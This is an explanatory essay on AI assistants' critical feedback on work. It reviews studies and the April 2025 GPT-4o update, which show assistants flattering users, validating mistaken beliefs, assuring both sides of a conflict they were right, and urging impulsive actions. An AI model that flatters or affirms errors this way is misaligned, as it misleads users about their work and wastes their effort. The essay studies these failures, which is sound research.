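# How AI assistants should give critical feedback on creative and professional work across cultures

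## What a critique contains and how assistants get it wrong

In a critique, a reader tells an author how good a piece of work is, why, and what to change. Teachers, editors and managers have always given critiques. Now AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text), also give them to people who paste in a story, report or business plan and ask what is wrong with it. The assistants' best-known weakness as critics is that they praise too much, but they also miss main faults and report faults that are not there. People in different countries, trades and classrooms also expect different forms of criticism, so the makers of an assistant used around the world have to decide which parts of a critique may change with the recipient and which must stay the same.

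Suppose a youth charity applies for a grant. The funder wants a summary that states who will take part, what they will do, and how the charity will know whether it worked. The charity's draft runs:

> Our project will transform how young people connect with nature. Through innovative workshops and strong partnerships, we will build lasting skills and confidence. We request £40,000 over twelve months.

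A flattering reply might be: "What a compelling summary! Your passion comes through and the vision is clear. You could add a touch more detail, but this is in great shape." A useful one might be: "This is not ready to submit. The funder asked who takes part, what they do and how you will measure the result, and the draft doesn't cover any of these. The sentence with the sum and the period is clear and can stay. The second sentence needs to give the number and age of the participants, what happens in a workshop, and the change you will measure instead of what it has now."

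The verdict is the critique's overall judgment of how good the work is for its purpose, in this case "not ready to submit". The findings are the specific strengths and faults, each with its evidence in the work. Here they are three unanswered questions and one clear sentence about money. The remedy is what the author should do about the faults. Delivery is how the critic presents all this, including the order, directness, softening, praise and formality. A critic could open with thanks, credit the budget sentence before raising the faults, and ask the charity to hold the draft back until it has answered the three questions. That would change the delivery but not the verdict or findings. The flattering reply gives a false verdict, cites no words in the draft to support its praise, and reduces the fault that would get the application rejected to "a touch more detail".

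Education researchers divide feedback in much the same way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) uses a framework in which well-formed feedback consists of praise, critique, advice and clarification. Praise and critique correspond to findings if they refer to something specific in the work, and advice corresponds to the remedy. Clarification, which the charity example lacks, is a question to the author about something in the work that leaves the critic unsure. The framework has no separate category for a verdict, but when Agostini and Picasso had seven language models assess teaching plans by 35 groups of trainee teachers, they asked each model for a total score as well as comments with examples and suggestions. Authors often need that overall judgment most, because they can't tell from a list of six findings whether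 to submit tonight.

### Face, politeness and sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or spare the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Researchers first measured it mostly as agreement with a user's stated belief, which they could check against a known answer. This measure misses the charity's case, because the charity stated no belief and there is no known answer for a grant summary. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) widened the definition with an idea from the study of conversation.

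Face is the image of themselves that people want others to respect in a conversation. The sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1955 how people can preserve or threaten it when they talk, and Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based a theory of politeness on it in 1987. As Cheng and colleagues apply the theory, a speaker protects someone's positive face by affirming their desired image, through agreement or flattery. The speaker protects their negative face by avoiding anything that would challenge that image, such as imposing on them or correcting them.

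Criticism threatens face in both ways. "Not ready to submit" withholds approval from whoever wrote the summary, and the remedy pushes them to do work they had not planned. No wording removes the threat entirely, so the easiest way to spare face is to leave the criticism out, which is less honest. But politeness and honesty conflict only over the criticism that hurts because it is true. Much of what stings, such as a sneer or a remark about the author's talent, carries no information about the work. A critic can drop that, thank the author and give credit for the sound sentence without being less honest.

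Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy as the *excessive* preservation of face, but it is hard to decide what counts as excessive. For some of their data, they use ordinary people's replies as the baseline. They grant that indirectness may fit the politeness norms of some cultures while making the message less clear in others, and they leave open what an ideal assistant would do. Their best way of separating sycophancy from custom is to present a model with the same personal conflict from each side. A model that assures both parties they did nothing wrong isn't following any moral code, and the 11 models they tested did this in 48% of cases. The same reasoning seems to apply to critiques, since a cultural norm may explain a gentle manner but can't explain a verdict that changes to suit whoever is asking.

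They also name forms of sycophancy that are easy to overlook in feedback on work, such as accepting the user's framing. If the charity asks only how to make its summary sound more passionate, and the assistant supplies more passionate adjectives, it has accepted that a lack of passion was the draft's problem.

### Five ways a critique fails

Empty praise is the most familiar failure. A mild example comes from *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), in which 70 students at the University of Munich sat a mock statistics exam and received feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4, which had the lecturers' solutions to work from. One question asked for all the measures of central tendency in a list. When an answer included the mean and the median but omitted the mode, GPT-4 pointed out the omission, wrote "Good work", and then reminded the student that answers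 must be complete. Short remarks of this kind appeared in 68% of the 276 pieces of feedback that the researchers coded by hand, though they made up only 3% of the text.

Herklotz and colleagues connect this praise with sycophancy. That may be right, but the exam platform's standing instructions also told the model to "consistently use positive, motivating language", so some of the praise was a response to those instructions. The praise was also not entirely indiscriminate, since students with full marks got far more of it than students with zero. The researchers, following the education scholars John Hattie and Helen Timperley, worry that such praise draws attention away from the task.

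A critic can also give a true but trivial finding instead of the main one. An assistant might correctly tell the charity that "innovative" is an overused word, but the summary would still fail if the word were replaced. This failure is hard to catch because every sentence in the critique is correct. There is little evidence on how often assistants do this. Among the earlier studies that Herklotz and colleagues review, two on programming exercises found that model feedback often missed the problem in the student's work. Another found that models did no better than human teachers on measures that included putting the essential features first, though this doesn't show that the models did badly.

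Assistants can also soften criticism so much that the recipient misses it. The clearest documented comparisons come from personal advice rather than work. In one from Cheng and colleagues, a parent asks whether it was wrong to call a daughter "young and stupid" during an argument. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, began by saying how complex and emotionally charged the situation sounded, then used a heading to assure the parent that they weren't alone in feeling frustrated. Google's Gemini was considerate but clear. It said that yes, it was wrong, acknowledged that the daughter's tone may have been disrespectful, and explained the effect of the parent's words.

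Assistants can also make the opposite mistake and criticize faults that don't exist. In the Munich exam, students had to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021 linking household income to holiday spending. Ten students correctly answered that each additional euro of income was associated with about 0.3021 euros more spending. The model marked them wrong and gave the correct figure as 30 cents. Herklotz and colleagues trace this error to the lecturers' sample solution, which said "30 cents". On another question, the model kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. As a result, it gave wrong values in 34 pieces of feedback, almost half of those for that question.

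About 7% of the pieces of feedback (167 of 2,389) contained an error, under a broad definition that included single mistranslated words. Thirty of the errors were in feedback on correct answers. The exam took place in January 2024 and the model is several generations old, so the rate is a poor guide to current assistants. How the errors arose is more instructive, because the model judged the work against a standard that was narrower than the task or out of date, and a newer model with the wrong brief could do the same.

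Herklotz and colleagues worry less about errors like the 30 cents, which most students would notice, than about fluent but wrong explanations of a concept, which a beginner cannot notice. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents who had used the feedback rated it rather or very useful. People who seek feedback on creative and professional work are probably more exposed to undetected errors than these students were, because a novelist who is told that the middle chapters drag, for example, has no model solution to check against.

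Harshness is the mistake assistants make least often, so this example comes from people. Much of the material in *ELEPHANT* comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. One poster had asked a woman out repeatedly for almost two months while she dodged the question. A commenter replied that if a person does not say yes then the answer is no, and added that the asking "looks desperate and creepy". The first point is a finding the poster can act on, but the insult adds little except hostility. Harsh feedback can also lack substance, since a reviewer who only calls a draft rubbish gives as few findings as one who only calls it wonderful.

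### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an assistant flattering people on a large scale began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

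A longer account followed on 2 May. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that steer the model in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. (Preference training, which moves a model towards the answers that raters prefer, tends to reward agreeable answers.)

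OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. User reactions can mislead in the same way when an assistant critiques someone's work, because flattery pleases the author for a while. The charity would probably have given "this is in great shape" a thumbs-up, since the funder's rejection would arrive weeks later and never reach the training data.

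OpenAI had already published a rule against this behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits models against their developers' published specifications, cites the update as an example of a model not following its specification and argues that outside parties should check whether models comply.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the spec is now organised under five values: serving what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, strengthening people's power to choose for themselves, and taking care. Honesty and care bear directly on critiques. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as including being truthful about what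 the model knows and what it is uncertain about, and care as including following relevant social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. In a critique, honesty would seem to govern the verdict and findings, and the norms mainly the delivery.

In the revised text, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. It warns too against the opposite error, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, help the person reflect, and leave the decision with them. On this reading, if the charity had asked only for a spelling check, the assistant should correct the spelling, mention the three unanswered questions, and let the charity submit the draft anyway if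 it chooses.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the new edition with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. OpenAI listed giving "critical feedback when appropriate" among the aims of the older edition, from early 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the company as wanting models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, so these phrases are better evidence of what it wanted in 2025 than of its present rule.

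Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a document it calls a constitution, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action for its emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, describes more concretely what the company counts as sycophancy. The study used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. These criteria were used to measure conversations about people's lives and are not rules for reviewing a manuscript. Still, proportional praise is a compact standard for a critic, and it rules out both grudging reviews of good work and gushing reviews of bad work. Frankness is harder to apply because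 it can mean naming a fault at all or naming it bluntly, and an assistant could do the first without the second.

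## What praise from an AI does to people's work

Flattery pleases people for a while, as OpenAI saw in April 2025, but this doesn't show whether their work gets worse. Researchers have measured four outcomes, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another. Quality is how good someone other than the author judges the finished work to be. The amount of revision is how much the author changes after feedback. Confidence is how sure the author is of the work or an idea behind it. Liking is how people rate the assistant and whether they would use it again.

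One of these outcomes can occur without the others. If the charity hears that its grant summary is "in great shape", it may like the assistant and feel more confident, but barely revise the summary and lose the grant. It may also ignore the praise, reread the funder's guidance and send in a good summary.

### Two emails and four personas

In the most direct test so far, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026), 198 people in the United States wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from an AI. In one email, a customer complains to a shop that sent cheaper headphones than the pair ordered. In the other, a tenant asks a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. Participants wrote each first draft alone, asked for feedback at least twice, and made all the changes themselves.

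Everyone used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with one of four personas, which are standing instructions that set the model's manner. The objective persona required the model to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly but respectfully, and skip unnecessary praise. The soft-sycophantic persona required it to affirm first and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona barred it from ever saying that the user was wrong. The baseline persona had no instructions about manner, so it showed the model's default behavior. All four also included a list of points the email needed to cover and instructions to point out problems without rewriting the draft.

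Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, on the scale of the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. It was not told which persona had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or final one. Scores rose under every persona, by 0.296 points on average. That is about the same as six drafts in ten rising by half a point and the rest not changing.

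| Persona | Mean gain in score | Adjusted final score compared with baseline (95% interval) | Words added | Edit distance (0 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.337 | +0.027 (−0.126 to 0.179) | 14.65 | 0.267 |
| Baseline | 0.285 | – | 8.88 | 0.226 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 0.316 | +0.042 (−0.120 to 0.203) | 6.69 | 0.194 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 0.239 | +0.036 (−0.114 to 0.186) | 8.78 | 0.234 |

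The adjusted column compares people whose first drafts had the same score, and it shows almost no difference between the groups (p = 0.959). If the persona had no effect on quality, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 96% of the time. The unadjusted gains seem to favour the objective persona, but the groups' first drafts had different scores.

This result doesn't show that the persona makes no difference. The interval for the hard-sycophantic persona runs from 0.114 points below the baseline to 0.186 above it. Since scores rose by only about 0.3 points in all, heavy flattery could still have reduced the usual improvement by more than a third or increased it by more than half. The objective persona's interval is about as wide. No group revised without an assistant, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from a second look at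 the draft.

The task was probably too easy to show much. About 64% of participants rated their written English as advanced, and 86% gave English as their language. They also had a list of the required points. Criticism, whether good or bad, makes little difference to someone who can already write a complaint about headphones. Naveed and Fain raise this possibility themselves, and suggest more complex tasks and human graders for future work.

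The clearest difference was in length. People with the objective persona added 7.96 more words on average than people with the soft-sycophantic one (95% interval 2.83 to 13.73). But length is a crude measure of revision, since someone can rewrite half an email without making it longer. The same two personas were at the extremes on edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed, but the differences among the four could easily be chance (p = 0.147). The hard-sycophantic persona came second on this measure, though it should have come last if flattery makes people complacent. These results are some evidence that a franker critic gets people to write more, but they don't show that the writing gets better.

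### When the assistant agrees with a mistake

In other experiments, sycophancy clearly affected results. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two programs that each trained a machine-learning model. The researchers had put four errors into each program. One error, for example, was failing to correct for data that contained ten times as many cases of one kind as of the other. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the model with a chatbot's help.

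Each student used two versions of the chatbot, one for each program, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One version was instructed to validate the student's beliefs. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistaken beliefs. On a scale where 0% is the original model's performance and 100% is the fully repaired model's, students averaged 49.29% with the corrective chatbot and 4.78% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). The second figure is too close to zero to count as an improvement. Results varied widely between students, and with only 24 of them the size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

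The mechanism is fairly clear. When a student suspected the wrong fault, the sycophantic chatbot encouraged them to pursue it, and they spent time on a fix that didn't help. Bo and colleagues classed 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot as unhelpful over-reliance, against 3% with the corrective one. The students also got worse information. In a separate check on questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge found the corrective chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one's 23%.

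Bo and colleagues set out to vary how much the chatbots agreed with people, not how much they flattered them, so people who used the more agreeable chatbot didn't necessarily get more compliments. In their illustration of the two chatbots, the corrective one opens with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". A critic can compliment someone and correct a mistake in the same sentence, and the correction seems to be what helped.

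Their pilot studies may help explain why the emails came out so alike. When a student asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved similarly, because the student had stated no belief for the sycophantic one to agree with. The researchers therefore made students write down their guesses first. A request for feedback on an email is also an open question. The hard-sycophantic persona was strictly instructed to agree with the user's claims, but a person who only submits a draft makes few claims. The persona was also instructed to point out problems, and it may have prioritized that instruction. If so, the sycophantic personas might have done more damage to writers who began by explaining what they thought their draft needed.

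Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a subtler kind of agreement, in which everything the assistant says is true. They used a classic psychology puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule that produced them. Here the rule was only that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, 557 participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received new sequences from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

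The chatbot's instructions differed among five groups. If someone guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess. A disconfirming one might offer 2-8-14, which follows the true rule but shows that the guess is too narrow. A third chatbot presented even numbers from a random list, regardless of the guess. A fourth was told to validate the person enthusiastically but not which sequences to choose, and the fifth was the default model.

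With random sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 14.1% with the disconfirming chatbot, 11.8% with the enthusiastic one, 8.4% with the confirming one and 5.9% with the default model. The difference between random sequences and the default model is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had predicted a difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, but it was not statistically significant. The difference between the default model and the disconfirming chatbot was barely significant.

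Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why a perfectly rational person would fall into this trap. Suppose that someone has seen some evidence *d₀* and gives each possible rule *h* a probability *p(h | d₀)*. They pick one rule, *h\**, as their guess and tell the assistant. An unbiased assistant would take the next example, *d₁*, from the real process. A sycophantic one draws it from *p(d | h\*)*, the examples one would expect if the guess were right. The person then updates their beliefs by the usual rule of probability:

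*p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)*

This would be correct if *d₁* were independent evidence. But the assistant chose it to fit the guess, and the average over all the guesses people might make and all the examples they might get back is

*E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)*

People as a group are no nearer to the truth than before they asked, but each person grows surer of their own guess because they keep seeing examples that fit it. This happens even without vanity or wishful thinking if they mistakenly assume the examples are a fair sample.

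An assistant that accepts the charity's view that its summary lacks passion does something similar, even if every phrase the assistant calls flat really is flat. The comparison is imperfect because a number puzzle has one right answer and a piece of writing doesn't. Batista and Griffiths note that in creative work it is often right to go along with the user's idea. A poet who has chosen not to rhyme doesn't need an assistant to question that choice in every reply, but may still need to hear that the third stanza makes no sense.

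### Whether people see through it

The calculation assumes people don't know the assistant's evidence is slanted, but regular chatbot users may know this quite well. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decision tasks from economics and neighbouring fields, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks, saying first which way they were leaning. They then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before making a final choice or went straight on to the final choice.

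The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between the two sides among people who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected the two sides to move further apart, as they should have if people took the chatbot's considerations at face value. People also made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer.

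In a third condition, the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning, and the share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%. The two sides then ended up about as far apart as without any chat, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and partly discount what it says. When the chatbot is more sycophantic than they are used to, they don't discount enough. This would explain why people who used AI at least weekly gained more from the ordinary chatbot than those who used it less often. But the researchers didn't observe people doing this, and most of their evidence on mechanisms is correlational. Part of the explanation is also that the chatbot mentioned useful facts and some opposing arguments.

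It isn't clear how far this comfort extends to critiques. An author can correct an inflated verdict by learning to read an assistant's "compelling" as "acceptable", but can't recover a finding that the assistant left out. If the charity discounts all praise, it will conclude that the summary is mediocre, but it still won't know that the summary doesn't answer the funder's questions. People could reason about what was missing in the decision tasks because each task was short and stated its terms in full, whereas the faults in a long manuscript are harder to guess.

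Conlon and Schwardmann also compared components of sycophancy. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, and flattery predicted them least. That fits the number puzzle, where the enthusiastic chatbot's users did no worse than the default model's, and the programming experiment, where the corrective chatbot was still complimentary. None of these comparisons properly isolates praise, but together they suggest that an assistant does most of its harm by omitting criticism or endorsing mistakes, and less by adding kind words. They also don't support the idea that flattery makes criticism easier to accept, since opposing arguments did not have more effect in conversations with more supporting ones.

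### Confidence and liking

Affirmation makes people surer that they are right, at least compared with disagreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people considered conflicts with other people. Participants who got an affirming reply felt more "in the right" than those who got a disapproving one. The difference was about 25% when people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat, and larger when they imagined themselves in someone else's. The reply's style, whether warm and human or neutral and machine-like, made no significant difference to this certainty.

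These results don't show whether affirmation raised certainty or disapproval lowered it, because there was no neutral reply for comparison. Other experiments suggest that much of the gap comes from disapproval. In the number puzzle, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default model and by 9.5 with the confirming chatbot, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming one and by 56.8 with random sequences. The last figure is less certain because people with random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final rating. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those with a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with a neutral one.

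A fall in confidence can be a good outcome. Most people in the number puzzle were wrong, and random sequences gave them reason to doubt themselves. The programming students got about as many quiz statements right after using the sycophantic chatbot as after using the corrective one, but their confidence was less accurate, with too little in true statements or too much in false ones. Someone with a draft needs confidence that matches the state of the work, but none of these experiments measured that for a piece of writing.

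People mostly like assistants that affirm them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on conflicts, participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were about 13% more inclined to return to the source for similar questions. Some described affirming models as "objective" or "fair". Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They usually said they felt understood and found the conversation easy, while people who picked the challenging AI more often valued the objectivity of its advice. All three AIs had the same instructions on tone, so people seem to prefer agreement as well as a friendly manner.

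Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern, though not among their email writers. In a second study, 200 other people used the same four personas to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the hard-sycophantic one 4.47. The objective persona also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). People's confidence in their opinion fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline.

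These ratings don't measure reactions to feedback on work. Someone who has given an opinion on plastic bags hasn't asked for a critique, and may well find correction more disrespectful than would an author who has asked what is wrong with a draft. The ratings also don't show whether people minded the disagreement or the way the persona expressed it, because the objective persona was instructed both to push back and to be brief and sparing with praise. Naveed and Fain say that they can't separate the two effects.

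There also seems to be a limit to how much affirmation people want. In the opinion study, the sycophantic personas were rated no better than the baseline, which was already quite sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, though the differences were under a tenth of a point on a 5-point scale. In the programming experiment, students rated the two chatbots about equally, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. So people tend to prefer affirmation to contradiction, but a company may gain nothing by making an ordinary model more flattering. The programming result is more worrying for anyone who relies on user ratings, because one chatbot wasted the students' time and their ratings didn't reflect it.

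### Writing for an AI judge

An assistant can affect people's work before it gives any feedback. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. About half knew that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the others knew that ChatGPT would. In both groups, a caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image earned a dollar.

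People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than the other group (251 characters versus 229) in less time (85 seconds versus 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests that more of them got help from other tools, including AI.

Whether the captions written for an AI judge were worse depends on who graded them and whether length is taken into account. ChatGPT graded all the captions and gave those written for it a lower average score than those written for a human (6.05 against 6.32 out of 9). Human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT (5.07 against 4.97). Both ChatGPT and the human graders gave longer captions higher scores, and among captions of equal length both preferred the ones written for a human. Almog and colleagues conclude that quality falls once length is accounted for.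 That is a fair description of the data, but people wrote more because they expected an AI judge, and the human graders thought the extra length made the captions better. An employer who wanted full descriptions might accept captions that were longer but somewhat worse for their length.

This experiment didn't directly test flattery, because nobody in it received praise or a chance to revise. It does suggest that people value approval from a machine a little less. Participants rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. Those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. If authors care less about an AI's good opinion, they may put less effort into a draft that only an AI will see, but its praise may also do them less harm. The experiment took place in November 2024, when far fewer people were used to having an AI assess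 them, and the effect may have changed since.

### Longer and harder work

No trial yet seems to have varied how much an AI praises a demanding piece of creative or professional work and then measured the quality of the finished piece. The nearest trials vary something else. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 354 students wrote essays that required subject knowledge and got feedback either from teaching assistants alone or from teaching assistants who could adopt or edit an AI's suggestions. The second group's revisions were better. The researchers credit this partly to the AI's coverage of every item in a detailed marking guide, which again suggests that the problems identified in the feedback matter, but they didn't test how much praise the feedback should contain.

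*VizCrit* (2026) comes closer to creative work. In this study, 36 novice designers used a tool that gave one of three levels of feedback: textbook principles, comments that drew attention to a problem, or comments that offered a solution. Feedback with solutions supported design quality and didn't hinder learning. It also made people feel more creative, but the researchers suspect that this feeling came partly from a sense of progress as they worked through the suggestions. If so, an assistant can inflate people's view of their own creativity without praising them.

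In a third study, *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), people from several professional groups assessed feedback from an AI writing tool. The tool's designers tried to avoid sycophancy by tying praise to particular achievements, such as a well-structured thesis, and placing it alongside criticism. All the groups rated the balance of praise and criticism highest, and interviewees liked the encouraging tone. Specificity received the lowest rating. These opinions don't show whether the feedback would help writers produce better work.

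A better trial would need people with something at stake, such as applicants for real grants, and expert readers who don't know what feedback each applicant received. It would also have to separate the effect of adding praise from the effect of leaving out criticism, which most existing experiments mix. One group could get all the findings in plain words, a second the same findings with generous praise, and a third the praise without the most serious finding. If the second group did as well as the first, makers of assistants could treat the amount of praise largely as a matter of taste. The charity belongs in the third group, and nobody has yet measured how funders respond to applications written after that kind of feedback.

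## What makes criticism usable

Even if assistants do most of their harm by leaving out criticism, having them criticize more may not help, because people can ignore criticism, misread it or lose heart. Research on feedback from teachers, managers and machines, most of it done long before chatbots, shows that feedback quite often makes people perform worse.

### When feedback helps and when it hurts

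The main evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, call it the most systematic study of its kind and report its results in detail. It covered 131 studies with 12,652 participants, and every study had a control group and a measure of performance. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.38 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who got feedback ahead of about 65% of those who didn't. (CEBMa's *REA Feedback Main Findings*, a review of the evidence for managers, gives the average as 0.41.)

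However, 32% of the effects were negative, meaning that people did worse with feedback than without it. Some of these results are probably due to chance, since small studies can overestimate or underestimate an effect. But the effects vary a great deal, and Kluger and DeNisi argue that this is because feedback moves people's attention among three levels: how to do the task, how hard to try at it, and matters beyond it, including the self. Feedback worked less well the closer it drew attention to the self. A comment on the charity's grant summary could make its author think about what the funder needs to know, or about whether they are any good at writing.

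Some of the comparisons bear directly on critiques:

| Feature of the feedback or task | Average effect where present | Average effect where absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Describes changes since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Praises performance on the task | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Aims to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Concerns a very complex task | 0.03 | 0.55 |

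These figures compare studies that may have differed in other ways, so they don't prove that praise or complexity caused the weaker results. The figure for complex tasks is still a reason for caution, because a novel or a business plan is more complex than most laboratory tasks. The figure for computers is mildly encouraging, though computers in 1996 could mark answers but not discuss a draft.

Hattie and Timperley put the average effect of feedback at 0.79, based on at least 12 meta-analyses. That seems too high to expect from a critique. The 13 effects they list have a simple average of about 0.53 and range from 0.12 for teachers' praise to 1.24 for feedback to special education students. The list also mixes comments on work with rewards and other kinds of prompting. The differences between these effects are more informative than the average. Effects were largest where students learned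 something about the task and how to do it better, and smaller for praise, rewards and punishment.

Praise can still help motivation. A later meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), as summarised by Hattie and Timperley, found that positive feedback made people more interested in an activity and more likely to return to it or persist with it. Tangible rewards such as stickers had the opposite effect on tasks that were already interesting. So a compliment might keep a novelist writing even if it doesn't improve the chapter.

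### Comments on the work and comments on the person

Hattie and Timperley sort feedback into four levels, illustrated here with comments on the charity's draft. Task feedback is about the product ("The draft doesn't say who will take part"). Process feedback is about how to produce it ("Take the funder's questions one at a time and answer each in a sentence"). Self-regulation feedback prompts authors to check their own work ("You know what the funder asked, so mark where the draft answers it"). Self feedback is about the person ("You're a gifted writer").

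In "The Power of Feedback", John Hattie and Helen Timperley consider feedback about the self the least effective kind. They say useful feedback helps someone work out what the goal is, how close they are to it, and what to do next. Praise like "You're a gifted writer" does none of this, and it draws attention away from the draft. It can also weaken the useful comments around it. They cite experiments by Ruth Butler in which students learned from comments alone, but not from marks, comments with marks, or praise.

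Praise can even suggest a low opinion of someone's ability. In studies by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, older students who were praised for succeeding inferred that the teacher thought they had little ability. When they were criticized for failing, they inferred that the teacher thought they were able but hadn't tried. Younger children drew the opposite conclusions. Hattie and Timperley say that praise for how someone did the work, such as applying a concept well, has more effect than other praise, but still not much.

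Butler's result challenges the view that a critique needs a verdict, because a verdict resembles a mark. But the charity needs to know whether it can submit tonight, while a student learning to write essays may have no such decision to make. "Not ready to submit" also identifies the standard the work falls short of, which "6 out of 10" does not. An assistant should probably give the verdict in terms of the work's purpose and leave out a score unless the author asks for one.

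Feedback on the work can also address the wrong part of it. Hattie and Timperley describe teachers who commented on spelling, presentation and length when the assignment was to create mood in a story. The comments may all have been correct, but they couldn't help the students create mood.

Timing and prior knowledge also matter. People study a correction most closely when they were sure they were right, and largely ignore it when they were unsure and turned out to be wrong. People who were unsure need teaching more than feedback. If the charity's author has never heard of measuring outcomes, they can't use a comment that only notes the lack of a measure, even if it's correct. The assistant should first explain what funders mean by measuring outcomes.

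### Wise feedback

Even a specific, correct finding does no good if the recipient thinks the critic is prejudiced. Wise feedback addresses this problem by pairing criticism with a statement of high standards and of confidence that the recipient can meet them. Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross tested it in 1999 on a case where a Black student may understandably mistrust a White critic because the student can't tell whether the criticism reflects the essay or a stereotype.

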